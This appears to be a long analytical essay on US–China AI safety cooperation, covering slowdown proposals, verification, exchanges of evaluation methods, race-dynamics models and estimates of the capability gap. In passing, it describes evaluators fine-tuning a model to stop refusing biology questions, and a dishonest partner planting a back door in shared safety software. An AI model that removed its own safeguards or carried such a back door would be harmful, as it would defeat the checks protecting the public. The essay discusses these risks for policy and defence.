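Colville thought that China's commitment to open models made a retreat from them impossible, even on safety grounds. That part of the critique now looks too strong. Alibaba's closed flagship model and DeepSeek's new release conditions suggest that companies have some choice, though Alibaba's reasons may well be commercial.

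Lending legitimacy is mostly a drawback of visible engagement. Joining a Chinese-led organisation lends the most, followed by summit declarations and public pledges that let a company advertise itself as responsible. A closed meeting on how to test whether models help with biological weapons gives Beijing very little to publicise. Conditional cloud hosting may or may not lend much legitimacy, since the host in effect vouches for the model, but only after seeing its test results.

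Colville accepts that China has to be included but objects to giving it the leading role. His advice to test assumptions against China's actions and performance suggests a good answer to his worry. Foreign partners can tie any public credit to particular results and define the risks under discussion narrowly enough to leave censorship out. For example, a joint statement on keeping models from helping with nerve agents doesn't endorse anyone's speech rules. This approach works less well for diplomats, who often can't agree on a joint text without vague language that each side interprets as it likes.

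### Talks that slow only one side

The remaining fear is that China would accept American restraint without showing any itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", and he couldn't see how anyone would convince them to stop without a meaningful way to enforce a deal. By September he was calling for a slowdown himself. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) presents this new position alongside his earlier one. Some critics thought his earlier view was right, including Leavy (2026), who also praised President Trump's instincts on the subject in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

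Amodei's January argument is about slowing down, but it could be extended into an argument against talks in two plausible ways. First, if both countries agreed to pause large training runs, journalists, courts and employees could expose an American lab that cheated, while a Chinese lab might be able to continue in secret. Second, even without an agreement, officials may want to protect the talks, and Washington might put off a new chip restriction so that Beijing doesn't walk out.

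A narrow lead makes unequal compliance much more dangerous. If American labs are 12 months ahead and observe a three-month pause that Chinese labs ignore, they are still nine months ahead afterwards. If they start three months ahead, the pause uses up the whole lead.

There is less evidence so far that engagement delays restrictions, since the ten-country declaration on China's access to AI technology came only two months after the official dialogue began. But the record is short, and nobody outside the government knows which measures it may have shelved.

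Beijing is also suspicious of American motives. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the September essay as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. The policy commentator Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while supporting limits on chips, computing power and models that would slow China down. Xiang is right that Amodei wants both. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that safety talks are a way for the United States to keep its lead, just as an American official could conclude that they are a way for China to catch up.

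Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a deal is possible even if each side expects the other to cheat. A workable pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so each government could be confident that the other was constrained too. This is the right kind of answer, but it depends on the verification that Amodei thought was missing in January. Amodei's September plan relies on outside evaluators who work inside American companies with roughly an employee's access. Beijing would have to allow something comparable inside Chinese labs, or both countries would need a way to check large training runs from outside.

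Many kinds of engagement don't require the United States to give up anything of this sort. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that the incident channel, then still a proposal, requires the two countries to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first. The channel might still fail. In 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But an unanswered hotline wouldn't slow down American labs.

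The same goes for meetings of scientists, who can't commit their countries to anything, and for exchanges of testing methods, whose main risk is leakage. If more Chinese companies join a pledge that Western companies have already made and then break it, the Western companies are no more constrained than before. Even domestic safety rules may affect the race less than critics suppose. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%, against a roughly tenfold American advantage in computing power. The critics are right, however, that under an unverified pause, a small lead would leave little room for misjudging the other side's intentions.

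## The case for narrow exchanges whatever the gap

A safety exchange with a Chinese lab can be worthwhile whether the lab is two months or two years behind the frontier, provided the exchange makes the lab's models safer but barely more capable. People who hold this view care less about the size of the American lead than about what each side would share and who would take part.

Sheehan gives the simplest version. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. Nobody can measure either quantity so precisely, but the example shows why the gap might not matter much. The cost of an exchange is roughly

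$$C = k \cdot w$$

where $k$ is the number of months of progress it gives the rival and $w$ is the harm each of those months does. As the critics of engagement point out, a close race raises $w$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w$ is 2 when the lead is wide and 10 when it is narrow. Technical help that saves a Chinese lab three months then costs 6 with a wide lead and 30 with a narrow one. A comparison of methods that saves it three days, a tenth of a month, costs 0.2 with a wide lead and 1 with a narrow one, which is cheap either way.

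Cooperation on safety appeals even to some people who want to protect the US lead. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours tighter chip controls but doesn't think they rule out such cooperation. They disagree with him about what the talks are for. McGuire hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings where technical experts share what works, without any bargaining.

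### How to look, but not what turns up

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Knight and Singer propose that the United States and China tell each other how they look for risks but keep the specifics of what they find to themselves.

American and Chinese experts could, for example, discuss how to organise a red team, which attacks a model's safeguards to find weak points. They could also discuss when to use language models as the attackers and how to test a model that browses the web by itself. They wouldn't reveal the particular tricks that get a model to misbehave. Similarly, Knight and Singer would allow discussion of filters that sit outside a model, but not of safeguards that require access to its inner workings.

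This goes further than RAND's preference for non-technical subjects, and there are reasons to be careful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Singer co-wrote, describes four risks of doing safety research with a rival. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or let a dishonest partner plant a back door in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to cooperate on than written protocols or methods of verifying claims. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, whereas a working evaluation may contain something one of them lacks. So the rule depends on how well people can separate a test's method from its content.

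### Comparing a test for dangerous biology

Suppose a British institute and one in Shanghai both test whether AI models know enough virology to help a novice make a dangerous virus. They meet to compare their written instructions for running and scoring the tests.

Something close to this already exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and Concordia AI convene a working group of people from organisations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to NTI (2026), evaluators in these places are developing methods in parallel, and many of them have little technical exchange with one another.

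In the invented meeting, the two institutes might divide things up like this:

| Part of the test | What each learns | What each withholds | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Their number, format and general subjects | The questions and correct answers | Which steps the other side considers hardest |
| Scoring | How graders award marks and how often they agree | Marking notes that describe a working procedure | A target for someone trying to build the capability |
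| Getting the model's best performance | Whether safeguards were on and how many attempts it had | The exact prompts and supporting software | Techniques that improve models generally |
| Comparison with people | Participants' training, time and tools | Transcripts and notes | Hazardous steps, or ways round a safeguard |
| Results | Whether both tests rank public models similarly | Scores of unreleased models | How strong an unreleased model is |

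Say each test has 100 questions of about equal difficulty, and the same open-weight model scores 30 on the British test and 60 on the Chinese one. The teams can explain the difference by comparing protocols, without showing each other any questions about viruses. The British team ran the model as its developer released it, and it refused 50 questions and got 30 of the other 50 right. The Shanghai team first trained the model to stop refusing, after which it answered every question and got 60 right. The British team learns that its score partly measured refusals, which is a serious flaw in a test of what the model knows.

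The British team might offer a lesson about laboratory studies in return. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, recommends splitting a procedure into segments so that participants can attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Otherwise, a participant who fails the first step provides no evidence about whether AI would have helped with the fourth.

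Questions are fairly easy to withhold. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), even the participants agreed not to share them. Marking schemes are harder to handle, because a full scheme for a virus-making task is close to a recipe. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which experts designed the scheme so that it wouldn't itself be hazardous. This is encouraging, although a vaguer scheme probably leaves graders more room to disagree.

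The most worrying leak is probably of the techniques evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A technique found for a safety test could therefore improve a rival's ordinary products. Full transcripts are also risky. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redaction, strong security and non-disclosure agreements. A non-disclosure agreement would be hard to enforce between Britain and China, so redaction looks more realistic.

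But much of a good protocol needn't be secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard under which developers would publish the number of questions, the scoring method, the safeguards in place, the techniques for drawing out performance and a sample question. Chinese labs could read such a report, so a private meeting that covered the same material would leak almost nothing extra. It would also give participants the chance to ask about failures and odd results.

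McCaslin and colleagues propose sending the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a safety institute, which would vouch for them publicly. The United States and China have no obvious third party that both trust. Knight and Singer suggest that the UK AI Security Institute could discuss risk management with each country, which would at least keep some contact going when relations are bad.

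### What each side finds out about the other

Some former American officials would hold talks even if the talks made no model safer. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026, Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that talking gives Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She said cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

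The argument that talks reveal information about the other side applies at any gap, though information about a close rival is presumably more useful. But the Chinese side learns things too, and if its officials hear that Americans come to look for exploitable weaknesses, they have good reason to send people who know very little. Sheehan makes a gentler version of the argument, in which talks build confidence that the other side understands a risk, if not confidence in its intentions. For example, an evaluator who asks detailed questions about refusals has almost certainly run the test, though the questions don't show whether any developer listened to the results.

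R. David Edelman, a technology policy expert at MIT, has spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not trust. Serving officials rarely have time for what he calls "100-hour dialogues", so outsiders can work through ideas that governments are free to adopt or disown. His colleague Ryan Hass adds that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before progress comes suddenly. This may well be true, but it makes it hard to know whether a dialogue that has shown no results is moving slowly or is useless.

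The dialogue has produced a bilateral glossary of AI terms, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) counts as part of a research network that grew while official cooperation broke down. The glossary is a modest result for years of meetings, but it is more useful than it sounds because the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

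### How capable the other side has to be

The gap still matters somewhat, because a lab far behind the frontier has little to test. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. If all of a lab's models score between 24% and 27%, comparing protocols won't show whether the lab's test can detect dangerous knowledge.

Chinese models are well past that point. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the best of them as comparable to leading Western models in dual-use biology, which can be used for medicine or weapons. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory couldn't rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its early-warning zone for biological and chemical risks.

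Advocates of narrow exchanges are right that the downsides depend little on the gap, but the benefit is larger when Chinese models are closer to the frontier. Reflection tested whether an early version of Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Moonshot's Kimi K3 would. The trial was too small to be statistically significant, but the choice of baseline matters, because an American developer can argue that its own release adds no risk if people can already download a Chinese model that gives dangerous help. A safer Kimi would weaken that argument for every developer.

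The evaluators also need some ability. Knight and Singer want China to invest in technical capacity, since cooperation is worth only as much as the infrastructure each side brings to it. Making this a strict precondition would exclude the Chinese evaluators with the most to learn. A more sensible minimum is that an institution has run serious tests of its own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory easily meets it, having assessed 18 models across seven areas of risk by July 2025.

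A few exchanges don't require a capable lab. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences and the customers, whichever model helped design the order. ChinaTalk notes that an international industry group for such screening admitted China's BGI Bio-Solutions in 2017, and that GenScript is also a member.

### From an evaluators' meeting to a release decision

A better test changes nothing unless a developer uses it and acts on the result. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a meeting improves the Shanghai test, a 30% chance that a lab then adopts it, and a 20% chance that the result changes a release. The chance of all three is

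$$0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.048$$

or about 5%. These numbers are invented, and a 5% chance of stopping a dangerous release could easily justify a few days of experts' time. But it would be a mistake to rely on it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to think the later probabilities are low. In both countries, the people who know how to test models tend to lack the power to act on the results, which the paper calls the "expertise-authority gap". CAISI, the American testing centre, works with companies under voluntary arrangements and can't block a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that runs no tests itself, although several of its members do. A Shanghai evaluator who comes home with a better protocol still has to persuade a company or a regulator to adopt it.

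A better test could matter for some decisions. DeepSeek's release rules, for example, rely on comparisons between models, and a faulty test could give the wrong answer. NTI also reports that developers use biological evaluations when deciding whether to strengthen safeguards or restrict access, though NTI has an interest in presenting these evaluations as influential.

Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twins had been born whose genes he had edited, China outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes and brought its rules closer to international standards, at least on paper. This shows that Chinese rules can change under outside influence, but the influence in this case was a worldwide scandal, which exerts far more pressure than a quiet meeting of experts can.

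In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because the incident channel agreed in September works only after something has gone wrong. He warns that an idea already adopted as American policy stands in the way. If both countries required a biological test before release, the quality of the test protocol would matter much more. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone release restrictions until the two sides had rebuilt some trust. The two views are compatible if each country sets its own requirement, without making it conditional on the other's, and the evaluators compare only the tests.

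On some subjects, even methods may be off limits for discussion. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the benchmark for judging a model's cyber capabilities is classified, because the thresholds could reveal something about cyber operations. Asia Society suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be easier to start with, since neither government wants those capabilities to spread.

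### The missing companies

Private companies build the models, employ many of the best testers and decide what to release, yet few of them take part in these channels. Edelman points out that companies generally aren't invited to intergovernmental talks, even though the private sector largely invented the technology. Unofficial talks are only somewhat better. According to China-US Focus, most participants in recent ones have come from foreign policy and the military, with few from industry.

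One partial exception is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge. It calls for coordinated safety evaluations with comparable results, and its listed contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax, Tencent and Baidu. It lists nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, and some contributors may only have commented on the text.

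Inviting the companies would make them more likely to change their conduct, but it would also put the people who know the most valuable secrets in the room with their competitors. Singer wants the American government to consult frontier developers closely, so that officials know what not to reveal, while staying alert to the companies' own interests. Chinese engineers could brief the Shanghai evaluator in the same way without attending the exchange. That depends on close working relations between labs and outside testers, which Asia Society finds less developed in China than in the United States. Without them, the British team's advice to its Shanghai counterpart might never reach Chinese developers.

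## How the size of a lead changes incentives for safety

Goldstein and Salib think a close race gives both sides a reason to stop, while Anthropic thinks it pushes companies to release models they haven't properly tested. Economists and political scientists have studied these incentives with mathematical models. The models can't prove either claim, because their results depend on their assumptions, but they make it much clearer which assumptions matter.

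### The leader's choice when precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

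A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s_1$, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below $s_1 - \Delta$. Overtaking is therefore worth almost $s_1 - \Delta$ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s_1$. It prefers to overtake if

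$$s_1 - \Delta > (1-e)s_1, \quad \text{which means} \quad s_1 > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

So $\Delta / e$ is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to cut corners and win. If $\Delta / e$ is 1 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

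This gives some support to people who want to protect the American lead, because a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But the formula describes teams that have no agreement. An enforceable deal to take full precautions would remove a 60% risk when the lead is 0.2 but only a 20% risk when it is 0.4. A small lead therefore makes an agreement more valuable, while making it harder for either team to be careful alone. This is roughly why Goldstein and Salib can start from the same close race as Anthropic and reach a different conclusion.

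The formula can also be used to compare trust with leaks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and even sharing technologies to reduce enmity, though sharing might also shorten the lead. Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so an exchange that lowers enmity by a fifth can shorten the lead by up to a fifth before the leader becomes less careful. If months were a good measure of capability, that would be almost five months of a 24-month lead but only about 24 days of a four-month lead. The critics are therefore right that a close race leaves less room for leaks. A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution can lose part of its lead without reducing safety, but it also gains no safety from lower enmity.

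### When the laggard is the greater danger

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, allows for luck. Two states gradually learn about a technology, and in each period each state either waits or deploys it. A state that deploys the most capable version it can build has the best chance of winning, but also the highest chance of causing a disaster that hurts both. It can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better, which is safer.

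If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk, as in the earlier model. But if the states are very hostile and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with its current technology, it takes the risk of deploying it. Catching up then makes the laggard safer, because it can deploy something equally capable that it understands better.

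Stafford and colleagues compare a competitor that is behind to a runner in a race. A runner far behind gives up, and one level with the leader can hope to win honestly, but one only a little behind may see cutting a corner as the only chance of winning.

Chinese labs that trail by months and can release strong models seem more like a competitor who is slightly behind than one who gives up. If so, a smaller gap could make them more careful. But it would be a mistake to rely on this result, because it is based on the assumption that a state learns how to handle the technology as it catches up. A lab that closes the gap through distillation might gain the capability without much of the understanding. The model also has only three levels of knowledge, so it can be used to compare a gap with a tie, but not to predict the effect of a lead shrinking from eight months to four.

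There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were behind tended to choose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. The most reliable predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so.

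These findings came from exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. The effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of their full analysis. The players also risked only their own payoffs, whereas a dangerous AI release could harm everyone. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that a frustrated laggard takes more risks, and somewhat stronger support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to the other.

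### What the rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding "decisiveness", which measures how reliably better performance wins. If one state's performance is higher by $d$ and decisiveness is $m$, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-md}}$$

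where $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not enmity. A performance advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88% chance when it is 20. As decisiveness grows, cutting a small corner buys a bigger improvement in the odds, so a close race usually becomes more dangerous. When luck matters more, states have less reason to give up safety.

Learning how strong a rival is can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may cut corners drastically when they discover they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority,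 but the United States entered the Space Race after the Soviet launch in 1957 revealed how capable its rival was.

Their result offers some support for Knight and Singer's rule that evaluators should share their testing methods but not their findings. Two labs that learn their secret models are almost equally capable may each decide to hurry. But anyone can already test a Chinese open-weight model, so this worry applies mainly to models the labs haven't released.

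Secrecy poses a separate danger if the two sides are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk, either racing or mutual restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At high risk, a firm no longer gains from racing, even if its rival keeps racing.

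The leader in this model may even pause while the follower catches up, because the two can then move at the pace of safety research. This is nearly the opposite of the view that a leader must protect its advantage to be careful. But restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide progress. Suppose two firms agree to develop at half speed, and each can conceal its internal models for six months. A firm that cheats by working at full speed will gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

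So secrecy may reduce the pressure to race in a one-off contest where openness would reveal that the rivals are close. But it undermines a continuing agreement in which each side needs to catch the other cheating, and Amodei's plan for a coordinated slowdown is much closer to that case.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a result between these views for two states competing to build superintelligence. Near parity favours a race. With a wider gap, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going. But if both states think losing control of the AI would be bad enough compared with what they would gain by winning, pausing is the best choice for each, even if the other races. Meetings between scientists might help by changing what officials believe about the danger, even if the gap stays the same.

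### When sharing safety knowledge helps

In a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues describe, closeness is dangerous because precautions slow labs down, so sharing precautions that slow them less should help. If a precaution reduced speed by half as much, then by the same reasoning as before, the leader could maintain a safety level of $\Delta / (0.5e)$. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 would then support a level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. The benefit would be smaller in a closer race, where a lead of 0.1 would support 0.4 instead of 0.2.

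Safety knowledge can make disaster more likely when rivals are still being cautious. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low at 0.3. If deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, there is a stable outcome in which neither state ever deploys it. Below about 17%, both states deploy it at every stage. Research that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states start deploying a version they had held back. RAND described the same problem with Pakistan and permissive action links.

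Highly hostile states are already more likely to gamble on deploying risky technology, so sharing safety knowledge with them is more likely to make them safer. Safety advice can't make a capable laggard less cautious if it will deploy its best technology regardless. Such advice should therefore be more useful to a lab that releases every model's weights than to one that sometimes withholds them. DeepSeek, for example, might use a new safeguard to justify releasing a model that it would otherwise have kept on its servers under its policy. Whether that is bad depends on how well the safeguard works after people modify the weights.

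Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about safety progress because firms in their model can keep pace with safety research and face no risk at all. Faster research also means that they give up less growth by doing so. If the risk jumps to a constant level whenever capabilities get ahead of safety, racing stops being stable once that level exceeds

$$(1-g)\alpha$$

where $g$ is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum speed of development, and $\alpha$ is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits. With $\alpha$ at 2, the threshold falls from 1.0 to 0.4 as $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A risk level of 0.9 would allow both firms to race in the slower case but not in the faster one.

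The disagreement is partly about how complete the safety knowledge is. Sharing a partial fix that tempts people to deploy a system that is still dangerous is worse than sharing a method that makes deployment safe. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until the work substantially reduces the risk.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary draft, study a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. They take the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is too far behind can't force the leader to make a deal, while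 one that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to accept.

They think sharing knowledge can work where paying the laggard can't, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. This is a problem for anyone who wants engagement without giving up any strategic advantage, since the bargain depends on the laggard's remaining strength.

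### Governments, open weights and extra racers

Each racer in these models is a single decision-maker, either a state or a firm, but real governments direct firms only partly. If China's regulators made every developer run the same test before release, a lab could be careful without worrying that a domestic competitor would skip the test. If officials instead pressed the labs to catch up with America, Moonshot's managers might be unable to keep a promise to foreign evaluators. The models leave out both cases, so an outsider can't use them to decide whether to approach the lab or the ministry.

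They also tend to assume that the racers themselves want to avoid a disaster, but a company may care much less about harm to strangers than about its own profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies three obstacles to slowing down: impatience for rewards, the part of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. A wide lead mainly reduces the competition, so a leader with no serious competitor could still be careless.

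Open weights are a bigger omission. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, so a Chinese lab that never took the lead would be harmless however carelessly it behaved. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer in an extension where the loser's precautions count too. Overall safety is then

$$\gamma s_w + (1-\gamma)s_l$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the safety levels of the winner and the loser, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the winner. Say the winner's level is 0.9 and the loser's is 0.3. If only the winner matters, overall safety is 0.9, but if both count equally it is 0.6. The states then have a reason to take even fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own. But the model still has no users who download a model and strip out its safeguards, and no competitors who learn from published weights and close the gap that way.

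Several of the models have only two racers, although Armstrong and colleagues allow any number. In one of their cases, with maximum enmity, public information, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Extra teams make it more likely that someone is close behind the leader. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms moves some of them from safety to speed. But more racers don't always make closeness worse. Stafford and colleagues find that in some cases with three racers, two leaders and one laggard are safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader.

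### Putting invented numbers on the trade-off

None of these models gives the value of engaging with a Chinese lab, so a simpler calculation is useful. It is only an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented:

$$\text{net value} = H \times p \times r - C$$

This splits the harm in the earlier formula into the harm at stake, $H$, and the share of it that safer conduct removes, $r$. The chance $p$ replaces the earlier $p_1 - p_0$, and $C$ is still the cost. The table uses the costs from the earlier three-day comparison of methods.

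| Case | Harm at stake | Chance of changing conduct | Share of harm removed | Strategic cost | Net value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wide gap | 20 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Narrow gap | 60 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Narrow gap, less responsive lab | 60 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.28 |

If the chance of changing conduct stays at 10%, narrowing the gap doubles the value of engagement, even though the cost is five times higher. If the chance falls to 4%, engagement does more harm than good. The break-even chance with a narrow gap is

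$$p = \frac{1.0}{60 \times 0.3} \approx 0.056$$

or about 5.6%. With a wide gap it is only about 3.3%. There is also a range in between, from 5.6% to about 7.8%, where engaging a close rival is still worthwhile but less valuable than engaging a distant one at the original 10%. Someone can therefore believe that a small gap lowers the value of engagement and still support it.

Being close to the frontier could make a lab either more or less likely to change its conduct in response to engagement. A lab with a strong model has more to lose from a serious accident, including foreign customers and perhaps a stock-market listing. But it also has more skilled researchers of its own and needs less foreign help, and it may be unwilling to lose even a few weeks when first place is within reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make it much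 harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. The results of engagement in China so far are probably a better guide than either argument.

The share of harm removed, $r$, is easy to overestimate when several labs can release similar models. If one lab becomes careful and its competitors don't, $r$ might be 0.1 instead of 0.3. The narrow-gap case then has a net value of −0.4, even with a 10% chance of success. A rule covering every Chinese developer would remove far more of the harm but might be harder to obtain.

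A small lead could also make the strategic harm larger or smaller, since it is easier to lose but leaves less to leak. If the comparison of methods saves a close rival a day and a half instead of three days, the harm falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the break-even chance falls to about 2.8%. Technical help that saves the rival three months wouldn't be worth giving even if it were certain to change the lab's conduct, because its harm was 30 with a narrow gap and engagement could gain at most 18 here.

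## How far Chinese models are behind

Estimates of the capability gap in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about nine months, and most of those with a clear method fall between four and eight months. The size of the gap affects the earlier argument about leaks, because the same leak removes twice as large a share of a four-month lead as of an eight-month lead.

Analysts disagree about how many months Chinese models are behind, partly because they test different skills and partly because they use different rules to convert scores into months. These rules are easy to overlook, but they account for a surprising amount of the disagreement.

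### From test scores to months

CAISI, the American testing centre, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both use versions of item response theory, a method from the study of exams. If students sit different mixes of papers, their raw marks aren't comparable, because some papers may be easier. Item response theory uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the students are AI models, and the questions are tasks from benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

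In CAISI's version, a model with capability $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its capability exceeds the difficulty by 2, it succeeds 88% of the time. CAISI finds the capabilities ($\theta$) and difficulties ($\delta$) that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that each 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by about ten.

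When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99% of the time. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second.

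CAISI measures the lag in months by finding when the best American models were at V4 Pro's level. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about eight months before V4 Pro, had a similar score. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart.

### Eight months or four

Epoch AI has made a similar comparison for each day from 2023 to December 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It measures how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model of that day, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of the series, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

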